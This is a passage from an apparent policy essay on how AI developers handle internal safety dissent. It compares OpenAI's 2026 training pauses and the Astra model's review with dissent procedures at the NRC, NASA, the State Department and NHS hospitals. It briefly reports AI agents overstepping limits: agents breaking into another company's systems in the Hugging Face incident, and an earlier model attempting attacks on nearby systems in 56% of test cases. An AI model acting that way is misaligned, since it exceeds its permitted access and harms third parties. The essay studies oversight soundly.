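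Kolter's committee can use its power more easily than the old board could. Delaying one model doesn't force employees to choose between their company and its leader, and it threatens the value of their shares far less. Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI would also have to tell two attorneys general why if it refused to comply with the committee. But if the committee stopped a model that employees and investors badly wanted, it would have to persuade them too, and it would need enough staff of its own to make the case.

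### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI confirmed several holds in its own announcements during the summer of 2026:

| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the Hugging Face incident; each resumed only after OpenAI had checked it |
| Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
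| Internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August; a significant amount was still on hold on 18 August |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |

Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI said the delays had been costly. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made them more urgent.

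Astra is a good test of whether a written rule can stop a project. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model with "Critical" cyber abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. Such a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

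On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new standard, but let other work on the model continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had not yet updated the framework.

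OpenAI can argue that it kept the promise in substance, because it specified new controls and paused whatever did not meet them. It also had evidence that the controls worked. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving a task, Astra never tried, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried in 56% of cases. But Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising the standard just when it needed one. This is a good objection, because people who write a standard while an expensive model is on hold know what answer their colleagues want. If OpenAI had written the standard a year earlier, no one could have adjusted it to fit Astra.

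The same critics see a further retreat in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The new framework omits the promise to stop developing models with critical abilities, and under California's SB 53 a company faces penalties for breaking the framework it files. OpenAI (2026) had already said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law required. If so, OpenAI can break its strongest promise to stop without violating SB 53.

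OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra followed in September. Anthropic's only confirmed delay is less well documented. In November, its spokesperson mentioned a postponed training run but did not say which model it was for, how long the delay lasted or who had asked for it.

These delays show that both companies will sometimes give something up for safety. They are weaker evidence of independent authority, because the announcements describe company decisions and do not show that anyone stopped a project against the leaders' wishes. Altman and Pachocki had publicly favoured slowing down, so they may have needed no persuading. Kolter's committee has formally asked for a delay twice, but he met no resistance, so nobody has yet seen what happens when OpenAI's executives want to release a model and the committee refuses.

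## Formal procedures for disagreement

A committee with the power to stop a release can use that power only if someone tells it what is wrong. A dissent procedure is a written process for recording, reviewing and answering disagreements, so that warnings depend less on one employee's nerve or contacts.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) distinguished reporting procedures from resolution procedures. A reporting procedure makes sure leaders know someone disagrees, but hardly obliges them to respond. A resolution procedure requires the organization to work through the dispute and try to settle it. Agencies whose disputes are mainly technical tend to have resolution procedures. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended one for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI.

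A whistleblowing hotline handles reports of misconduct such as fraud or retaliation, and its investigators determine whether someone broke a rule. An evaluator who thinks a test was too easy isn't accusing anyone of breaking a rule, so an investigator could correctly find no misconduct and close the case without anyone having looked at the test.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, has the most fully documented procedure for resolving disagreements. It expects employees to talk to their supervisors first. If that fails, they can refuse to endorse a draft document, which the agency calls non-concurrence, or challenge a position it has already adopted by filing a Differing Professional Opinion. An employee whose non-concurrence fails can file a Differing Professional Opinion once the document is issued.

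The rules that the NRC (2023) issued for these opinions work as follows:

1. An employee or contractor files a form describing the agency's position, their own view, the likely consequences of ignoring it and an alternative.
2. A program manager screens the form within 10 business days and may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally.
3. The agency takes up to 10 business days to appoint a panel, normally of three experts. One usually comes from a list the filer proposed, and the chair normally works in another office.
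4. The panel agrees on a written summary of the issues with the filer and reports within 75 business days. It is not supposed to consider the filer's motives or qualifications.
5. A senior official has 30 business days to decide and to explain the decision in writing.
6. An employee, though not a contractor, then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The target for answering an appeal is 77 business days.

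The NRC keeps the file for 30 years and considers publishing it if the filer asks. It does not accept anonymous opinions, but a manager can file on someone's behalf without telling anyone else that person's name. If an opinion suggests an immediate danger to the public, managers must consider acting without waiting for the panel.

The procedure's main weakness is the fifth step. The official who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed document and need not follow the panel's recommendations.

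The NRC's process for differing professional opinions has also been slow. The five stages before an appeal add up to 135 business days, or about 27 weeks. *DPO-2006-004* (2010), a case file published by the NRC, records an opinion filed on 30 May 2006, a decision on 18 December and an appeal a month later. NRC records show that another opinion was filed in October 2008 and decided the following May.

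In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for these opinions to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the target for them is now 11 to 15. Congress had told the agency to match its effort to the safety significance of each dispute, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had made a similar argument. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and a new screening tool ranks cases by importance to safety.

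Two trial non-concurrences averaged 7.5 business days, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the agency can settle a hard dispute that fast. The screening tool also carries a risk. People often file because they think the agency has underestimated a danger, so whoever ranks the danger at the start already decides part of the dispute.

### What happened to people who filed

Staff rarely use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions since 2004 and had decided 24 of them. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Filers who had left the agency might have been less satisfied.

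Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a much unhappier group. About three-quarters of the surveyed staff who had made formal objections reported poor performance reviews afterwards. About 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The two surveys probably covered different procedures, since this one seems to be about non-concurrences. Objecting to a draft holds up close colleagues who want to finish it, which may explain some of the difference.

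The agency's own study of reprisal, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), shows that such reports are hard to check. The inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings fell right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that filing caused the drop. The study found only about five formal complaints of reprisal in three years and suggested that employees might be afraid to make them. In a 2015 staff survey, about 62% were willing to use the procedures and 15% were not. Of those unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences.

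In a separate survey covering cases closed from 2014 to 2016, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion reported some negative consequence, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The NRC blacked out the number of respondents to protect their identities, so there could have been only one.

The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but it did not change significantly after 2009.

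### Diplomats, NASA engineers and hospital staff

Other organizations have different rules for who answers a dissenter and how quickly. The table gives the NRC's current target and the usual rules of three others.

| | NRC Differing Professional Opinions | State Department Dissent Channel | NASA formal dissent | Freedom to Speak Up Guardians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees and contractors | Employees who are US citizens | Members of a program or project team | Any worker, including students and volunteers |
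| Who reviews | Expert panel, then a senior official | The Secretary of State's policy planning staff | Managers and technical authorities one level up | A manager whom the guardian finds |
| Deadline | 11–21 business days | Reply normally within 30–60 working days | None fixed; quick oral hearing if urgent | None set nationally |
| Appeal | Top manager or commissioners | None | Level by level to the administrator | None, though workers can go to the board or a regulator |
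| Record | Case file kept for 30 years | Confidential message and reply | Written decision in the project's records | Confidential log, with anonymous totals reported |

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy. It is mainly a way to report disagreement, since the policy planning staff sends the message to the department's leaders and drafts a reply, but no independent panel examines the argument. Diplomats use it a handful of times in a typical year, and the department does not publish a count of the outcomes.

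Messages sent through the channel do reach the Secretary of State. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Antony Blinken, then Secretary, said he had read and answered the message. But the warning came very late, when the withdrawal had been under way for months, and Kabul fell on 15 August.

The State Department's rules forbid reprisal, but employees who dissent can still put their positions at risk. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a dissent by 20 of his staff over American silence about killings in East Pakistan. The department recalled him from his post. In January 2017, when about 1,000 employees backed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

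NASA team members can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their different positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management and of the technical authorities. If time is short, they can present the case orally with everyone affected in the room and write it up later. NASA has little data on how well this works. In a review for the NRC, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) noted that NASA's only performance measures were questions in its safety-culture surveys.

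NASA's investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule describes how people in the program treated dissent. The capsule's first crewed flight, in 2024, was supposed to last eight to 14 days. According to NASA, propulsion problems extended it to 93 days, and the agency brought the capsule back without its two astronauts. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that an independent team finished the investigation in November 2025 and that NASA released the 311-page report on 19 February 2026.

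NASA's report on Starliner described people berating safety engineers and a climate in which others ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", not hardware. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) saw many of the same problems he and his colleagues had found in the loss of Columbia.

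These findings are about behaviour in meetings, so they are weak evidence about the formal procedure itself. But an engineer whose colleagues have berated her for speaking up is unlikely to file a written dissent when she has to keep working with them. The doubters at NASA did sometimes prevail, as when the agency chose the more cautious way to bring the astronauts home even though Boeing was confident that its capsule could carry them.

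England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians came out of a 2015 review by Robert Francis, who had led the Mid Staffordshire inquiry. Every hospital trust must appoint one. A guardian listens to a worker's concern, finds a manager who can deal with it and reports back, but does not rule on who is right. In the year to March 2024, guardians handled more than 32,000 cases. Fewer than a fifth involved patient safety or quality of care, and many of the rest were about colleagues' behaviour. In about 4% of cases, workers said they had suffered for speaking up.

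A guardian is much easier to approach than an NRC panel, which helps explain the huge difference in numbers. Getting an answer is harder than raising a concern. In the health service's 2023 staff survey, about 62% felt safe raising a concern, but only half were confident their employer would address it. In 2025 the government decided to close the national office that supported the guardians but keep the guardians.

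### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, lets employees use an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. The company's Preparedness Framework allows any employee to use that policy to report a possible breach of the framework or a concern about how the company implements it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of breaches. But the framework doesn't name a technical reviewer for an employee's concern, set a deadline for answering it, provide an appeal or require OpenAI to delay a release.

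In the scaling policy that applied in 2025, Anthropic promised to investigate breaches that staff reported anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, correct those it confirmed and inform the board of serious ones. It also said it would ask internal and external experts for feedback on its reports about a model's abilities, probably before deciding in high-stakes cases. Expert feedback comes closer than breach reporting to settling a technical disagreement, but the company could choose whom to ask.

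xAI's 2025 risk framework was much shorter on the subject. It said that employees had whistleblower protections if they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which does little for someone who wants a colleague to rerun a test.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures are mainly for reporting violations of the company's own rules, but a researcher can think a model is dangerous even when everyone has followed those rules. The anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires also accepts reports of a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but an evaluator who only suspects that a test was too easy may not be sure enough to use it.

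### How researchers scored the promises

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published frameworks of 12 developers. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI drew 65 weighted criteria from risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion, giving quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic's promises earned it 90% for speaking up, which counted towards risk culture, one part of the governance score.

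Anthropic had the highest overall score of the 12, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. A company can therefore promise to protect people who raise concerns while being vague about which risks would make it stop.

The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that scoring involved judgement. A high score for speaking up is therefore weak evidence that an objection would get a technical answer before a launch. It might also be hard to find someone independent to give that answer, since seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, whom Hastings-Woodhouse had suggested as reviewers of dissent.

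### An invented example, five days before release

In this invented case, a developer considers a model's hacking ability dangerous if it solves 50% of a set of tasks. Its new model, due for release in five days, has solved 30%. An evaluator thinks the test gave the model too little time. She gives it more time on six of the tasks it failed, and it solves four. Six tasks are too few to prove much, but the result is a good reason to rerun the whole set.

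| Stage | Under the NRC's procedures | Under OpenAI's published rules |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | Her supervisor could order a full rerun at once | Her manager could do the same |
| Formal objection | She refuses to endorse the draft safety report, and the agency has to respond | She tells the Safety Advisory Group's staff, uses the policy on raising concerns, or both |
| Review | The target is 11–15 business days | The group can ask for more research; an employee's report has no fixed deadline |
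| Release day | The report is unfinished, so managers must wait or hurry the review | The release can go ahead while the company considers her report |
| Afterwards | She can file a Differing Professional Opinion and appeal | She can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation |

She could get an answer through either route on the first day, and most disagreements should end there. After that, the NRC's procedure would probably delay the answer to her concern. Even the two quick trial cases took longer than the five days she has. The delay would protect the public only if managers held the release until the answer came. Under the old target of 135 business days, a decision might have come after the developer had replaced the model.

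The nuclear procedure could also drop the concern at the initial ranking. A screener who looked at the official score of 30% might think the concern unimportant, even though the person who raised it disputes that score.

At OpenAI, the best result would come from the Safety Advisory Group, which has the expertise to understand her six tasks and can ask for more work before making its recommendation. She could lose there if a summary for the group included the 30% but left out her rerun. She could also lose if the person handling her report treated it as an alleged breach, found that the team had run the required test and closed the case. OpenAI's published rules do not prevent this, though it may have internal rules that do.

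NASA's oral hearing would suit her better than either. She and the test's designer could spend a morning writing down what they agreed on, present the case to a more senior manager that afternoon and have the full set rerun before the release. A developer would need to add a rule that the launch waits for the result.

### Can a procedure absorb dissent?

Critics can object that a formal procedure lets an organization receive dissent politely without changing anything. The dissenter feels heard, the manager can show that everyone followed the rules, and the project continues. A written rejection of the objection may even make the decision look better examined than it was.

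Some evidence supports this. The people Harrison interviewed at the NRC largely agreed that the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views. That is a decent reason to listen to employees, but procedures that never changed a decision would do little to protect people living near a reactor.

Timing can have the same effect without anyone intending it. After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in December 2016, the NRC let one reactor run for up to 62 days with only one such generator, although its licence allowed 10. Agency staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals. Lochbaum (2017) discussed the agency's handling of them in *NRC's Decision Making* that August, months after the permission had expired. By then, a ruling for the dissenters could have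 changed only later decisions of this kind.

A much longer case only partly supports the objection. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began warning in 1991 about how the agency let plants judge cracks in steam-generator tubes. In 2001 an expert advisory committee found merit in several of his concerns, and the NRC added them to its research plans. The procedure eventually acted on his dissent rather than absorbing it, but this took a decade. During that decade, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* examined the complaints about the process and found it slow.

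The seven filers who told the NRC that the process had added value are better evidence against the objection, since people who lose an argument have little reason to praise the procedure. Formal cases also exclude disputes that a manager settles early, knowing that the employee could otherwise file. Harrison noted that the agency cannot measure these early settlements, and warned that a rise or fall in filings doesn't show whether a procedure works.

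A count of outcomes would be more useful. The NRC publishes summaries of many decisions, so a researcher could count how often an opinion led the agency to change a decision, add a condition or order a new test. AI developers could publish the same figures without revealing secrets, along with how many days each answer took and whether the model had already been released when the answer came.

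## What causes the conflict, and how often dissenters are right

Counting outcomes would show how often an organization acts on dissent, but not why managers resist it or whether the dissenters are right. Both questions affect which remedy to choose. Fines for executives make sense if executives ignore dangers they understand, but do little if they honestly see no danger. Giving dissenters more power helps only if they are right often enough to justify the delays they cause.

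### Four explanations

The most familiar explanation is that managers know a decision is dangerous but go ahead because the likely gain is larger than the likely penalty. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, called this the "amoral calculator" model. Ford's executives came close to it, since company documents about the Pinto compared the cost of redesigning the car with a figure for the lives this would save. But Vaughan also cited a study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Companies may calculate more often than public bodies, and managers who do so have good reason not to write it down.

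Vaughan's own explanation was the normalization of deviance, in which even the people best placed to object come to see the risk as acceptable. She reported that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the call on the eve of Challenger's launch expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. The one who feared the worst had said nothing, in keeping with NASA's norms about who could speak. Penalties would deter few people in this situation, because nobody thinks they are doing anything wrong. But Feynman found that NASA's engineers and managers gave risk estimates a thousand times apart, which is hard to explain if they shared a view of the risk.

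The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's account left out the "extraordinary display of power" that overcame the engineers' objections. On his view, people disagree about a risk and know that they disagree, and whoever has more authority decides which view counts. He pointed out that people who later left the organization described the night the engineers were overruled very differently, and concluded, "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." People who left may have grievances and people who stayed have jobs to protect, so either group's account could be biased.

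Vaughan and Perrow disagree mainly about how to interpret the facts. Both explanations can be true, since an engineer can lose an argument to a more powerful manager and still not expect anyone to die. Vaughan's explanation better fits the years when engineers and managers accepted the O-ring erosion together, and Perrow's better fits the evening before the launch.

Power can also shape the official account of an accident. Perrow described research by his student Leo Tasca on four ship collisions. In each case, government investigators had neglected or ignored evidence that would have made the shipowners liable, and a court later heard that evidence and made the owners pay. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013) makes a related point about who "holds the pen" after an accident. This applies to AI developers because OpenAI wrote most of the public history of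 how its employees responded before the Hugging Face breach.

The fourth explanation is competition between developers. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff, and the danger hardly changes because its rivals carry on. Since no company can make the others slow down, each keeps going whatever its leaders believe. This explanation fits the public record of 2026 unusually well. For example, Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with an employee who had resigned in protest, but his company kept training models.

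Competition is also a convenient excuse, because outsiders can rarely check whether a rival was about to overtake. Organizations can take dangerous risks without a rival. NASA had no competing shuttle to beat, and Mid Staffordshire cut its nursing to meet financial targets. Competition also doesn't fully determine what developers do, since OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks at considerable cost.

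| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing trade-off | Managers privately judge the danger much as dissenters do, and change course when penalties rise | Fines, personal liability, dismissal |
| Shared culture | Most potential objectors accept the risk too, and new managers soon agree with them | Outside reviewers, less schedule pressure, more weight for unquantified concerns |
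| Power | Colleagues still agree with the dissenter after the decision, and the same evidence succeeds when a senior person presents it | Independent authority, protected reporting, outside investigations |
| Competition | Leaders openly agree with dissenters but will not stop alone, and companies with different cultures behave alike | Rules that bind every developer |

The New York Times' report about the two OpenAI employees shows what evidence could distinguish these explanations. Executives reportedly told them that testing had to keep to schedule. If the executives' notes show that they believed the warning, they made a knowing trade-off. If most of the testing team also thought the risk was ordinary, culture is the better explanation. If the team privately agreed with the two employees but went quiet after the executives answered, power is the better explanation. A rival's launch date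 in the same notes would point to competition. More than one explanation may be true, in which case a remedy for only one cause would leave the others in place.

### Why nobody can install a safety culture

Companies that accept the cultural explanation often try to fix the culture directly, with training, slogans and surveys. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warned against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They described culture as making certain actions possible, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. But the override holds only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster.

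In experiments, appointing an official critic to argue the other side had limited effects when the dissent wasn't sincere or when colleagues saw it as a formality. A critic without independence, information, protection or influence can make a decision look well examined without changing it.

Kroll and colleagues took the comparison with an operating system from the sociologist Susan Silbey. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she argued that talk of safety culture hides differences in interests and power, and often ends up making the lowest-ranking workers responsible for safety. A company can easily blame its workers' behaviour for a problem with its staffing budget. BP named tired workers as a root cause of the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery, but an outside panel replied that management relied on routine overtime to meet production needs instead of hiring more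 people. The panel's report used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, so the phrase doesn't always stop people from looking at management.

Dekker and Nyce had a similar doubt about teaching junior staff to speak up. Some hospitals train surgical teams so that anyone can question the surgeon, but trainee surgeons still need letters of recommendation from senior surgeons. An AI developer has the same problem if it encourages evaluators to object while product executives influence their promotions.

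Silbey also suggested that competing groups with power of their own can make a technology safer. If so, conflict between safety and product staff doesn't necessarily mean something has gone wrong, and a company that ended it by making everyone think alike might become more dangerous. But in Scott Sagan's study of the US nuclear forces, which Silbey described, rival groups hid information about near misses and learned little from them. Two strong groups probably make a company safer only if neither can hide its test results from the other.

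### How hindsight and selection flatter dissenters

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how easy an outcome was to foresee once we know it. Edward Tufte, who criticized the slide about Columbia's foam strike, also criticized the charts Thiokol's engineers made before Challenger's last launch. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) objected that he had judged the engineers as if they knew the launch temperature of every earlier flight, when they had tried to get those figures and failed. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, co-wrote the paper, so he was defending himself as well as correcting the record.

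The disagreement continues. Vaughan wrote that, in hindsight, the engineers did have the data, and even Perrow, who sided with them, wrote that they "fumbled the ball". Perhaps NASA and Thiokol had the figures, but the engineers did not have them that evening. It is hard to look at the complete chart today and imagine not having it.

Hindsight also makes warnings sound more definite than they were. Most of Thiokol's engineers were right to recommend against the launch, but they did not predict that the shuttle would break apart.

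A separate problem is that researchers usually start with a disaster and search backwards for someone who saw it coming. Vaughan wrote that the shuttle had 60 million parts, so someone had probably worried about a great many that never failed. No commission went through the files to find those people. Even real accidents can be overlooked. Dekker and Nyce noted that two years before the Exxon Valdez disaster, another tanker leaked about a million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Alaska. The oil never reached the shore, and few people noticed.

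Case selection can also hide correct dissent. When a manager heeds a warning and engineers quietly fix the fault, there is no accident and usually no case study. So we can't tell from the famous cases how often dissenters are right, or even whether those cases overstate or understate it. Sagan avoided part of the problem by searching the archives of a system that had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, where he found repeated near misses. A study of AI developers would also need to collect every written objection before the outcome was known. In a study like that, the objections to Discovery's launch in 2006, after which the shuttle landed safely, would count as much as Boisjoly's.

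### GPT-2, a warning nobody can settle

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how hard it is to judge whether a warning was right, even in a well-documented case. The caution came from OpenAI's leaders rather than from internal dissenters, but the difficulty is the same. The leaders feared that people would use the model to produce convincing false text, so in February OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and released larger ones over the following nine months. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits. In August OpenAI said that it planned to release the full model within months, but that it could change its mind if a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to.

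OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By that measure, the warning looks like a false alarm. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the previous version's 6.72. Other organizations had released larger models by then, so holding back GPT-2 would have achieved less and less.

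Other findings made the fear look reasonable. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, and the company did not consider that accurate enough to use alone.

The lack of known misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. GPT-2 has been freely available since 2019 without any widely known disaster, which is good evidence against the worst fears, but nobody had that evidence in February 2019. When OpenAI and Miles Brundage later disagreed about the release, OpenAI judged it by the result, while Brundage considered what people knew at the time.

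### Usually wrong, and still worth heeding

Even an accurate group of reviewers can be wrong most of the time when serious flaws are rare. Suppose that 2% of releases have a serious flaw, and that reviewers object to 80% of the flawed releases and 10% of the sound ones. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 releases, the results would be:

| | Reviewers object | Reviewers do not object | Total |
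|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No serious flaw | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 objections (about 14%) are correct. That rate is still seven times the 2% chance for a release picked at random, and about 30 times the chance for a release without an objection.

After an objection, the company should hold the release if 14% of the harm a serious flaw would do is greater than the cost of the delay. The harm therefore has to be more than about seven times that cost (114 divided by 16). This assumes the delay always prevents the harm. If it does so only half the time, the harm has to be more than about 14 times the cost.

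Product staff would see these reviewers very differently. In a company that makes ten releases a year, a product manager who stays for four years can expect about four false alarms, and has a slightly better than even chance of never seeing a correct objection. If she never does, she could honestly say that, in her experience, the safety team has always been wrong. A safety researcher could just as honestly reply that it was right to object each time, because the possible harm was 20 times the harm from waiting. They don't disagree about any fact, and neither has to be careless or hysterical.

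The same figures show why a company should not judge reviewers by how often they are right. Suppose false alarms damage their careers, so they object to only 40% of flawed releases and 2% of sound ones. Their objections are now correct about 29% of the time, twice as often as before, but they miss 12 of the 20 serious flaws instead of four.

A second opinion is a better way to improve accuracy. If two reviewers with the original error rates work independently and both object, the chance of a serious flaw rises to about 57%. Agreement between two friends who trained together and read the same forums adds much less, because their judgments are not independent. Developers therefore have a practical reason to hire evaluators from outside the AI safety community as well as inside it.

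Product staff can reasonably reply that the rule supports holding almost any release if the feared harm is large enough. Someone who fears human extinction could use it to block a release that the reviewers had approved, because the chance of a flaw is still not zero. The size of the harm is often the least certain number in the calculation, and the person objecting may be the one who supplies it. The calculation works best when both sides have agreed, before the disputed release, which harms to count and roughly how large they are.

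### Where NASA and hospitals stop being a guide

No AI developer could do this calculation with real figures, because the industry has no agreed measure of failure. NASA could measure erosion to a thousandth of an inch, and Bristol's doctors could compare their death rate with the national one. People argued about what those numbers meant, but they were measuring the same thing. At an AI developer, one person may call a model's flattery a serious flaw and another may call it a matter of tone, so they can still disagree years later about whether an objection was correct.

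AI safety has no established profession that could supply such measures. Kroll and colleagues observed that nobody speaks of "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine", because both fields have long had rules and institutions that make safety a normal expectation.

Much of the harm from AI also falls outside the company. NASA lost its own astronauts and shuttle, and a hospital's victims are its own patients, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Suppose a flaw would do $200 million of harm and a delay costs $10 million. With a 14% chance of a flaw, the expected harm is $28 million, so the release should wait. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $2.8 million, and releasing the model looks cheaper than delaying it. A finance department could reach this answer by leaving out other people's losses, even if no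 one intended harm.

Finally, AI models change much faster than rocket boosters or heart surgery. NASA and Thiokol studied the same basic joint for nine years and still misunderstood it. AI developers may replace a model within months, so reviewers' past record can quickly become misleading. If the share of flawed releases rose from 2% to 10% because new models were more capable, the same reviewers would be right in about 47% of their objections, but product staff would still remember the years of false alarms. The share of flawed releases could also fall if safeguards improved faster than capabilities, and reviewers would then seem to be getting worse.

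Kroll and colleagues think that people exaggerate how exceptional AI is. Their best example comes from the technology industry, where engineers who keep large online services running often have an "error budget", a limit on failures such as downtime. Leaders agree in advance that new features will wait when a service exceeds its limit. They can usually overrule this, but the engineers' culture deliberately makes that difficult. A similar advance commitment would help an evaluator who has a worrying result.

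However, error budgets work under conditions that AI safety often lacks. An outage is easy to count, and it loses the company money and customers. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, binding rules have to come from outside. An error budget for harm to strangers would need someone outside the company to define the errors and make the company pay for them.
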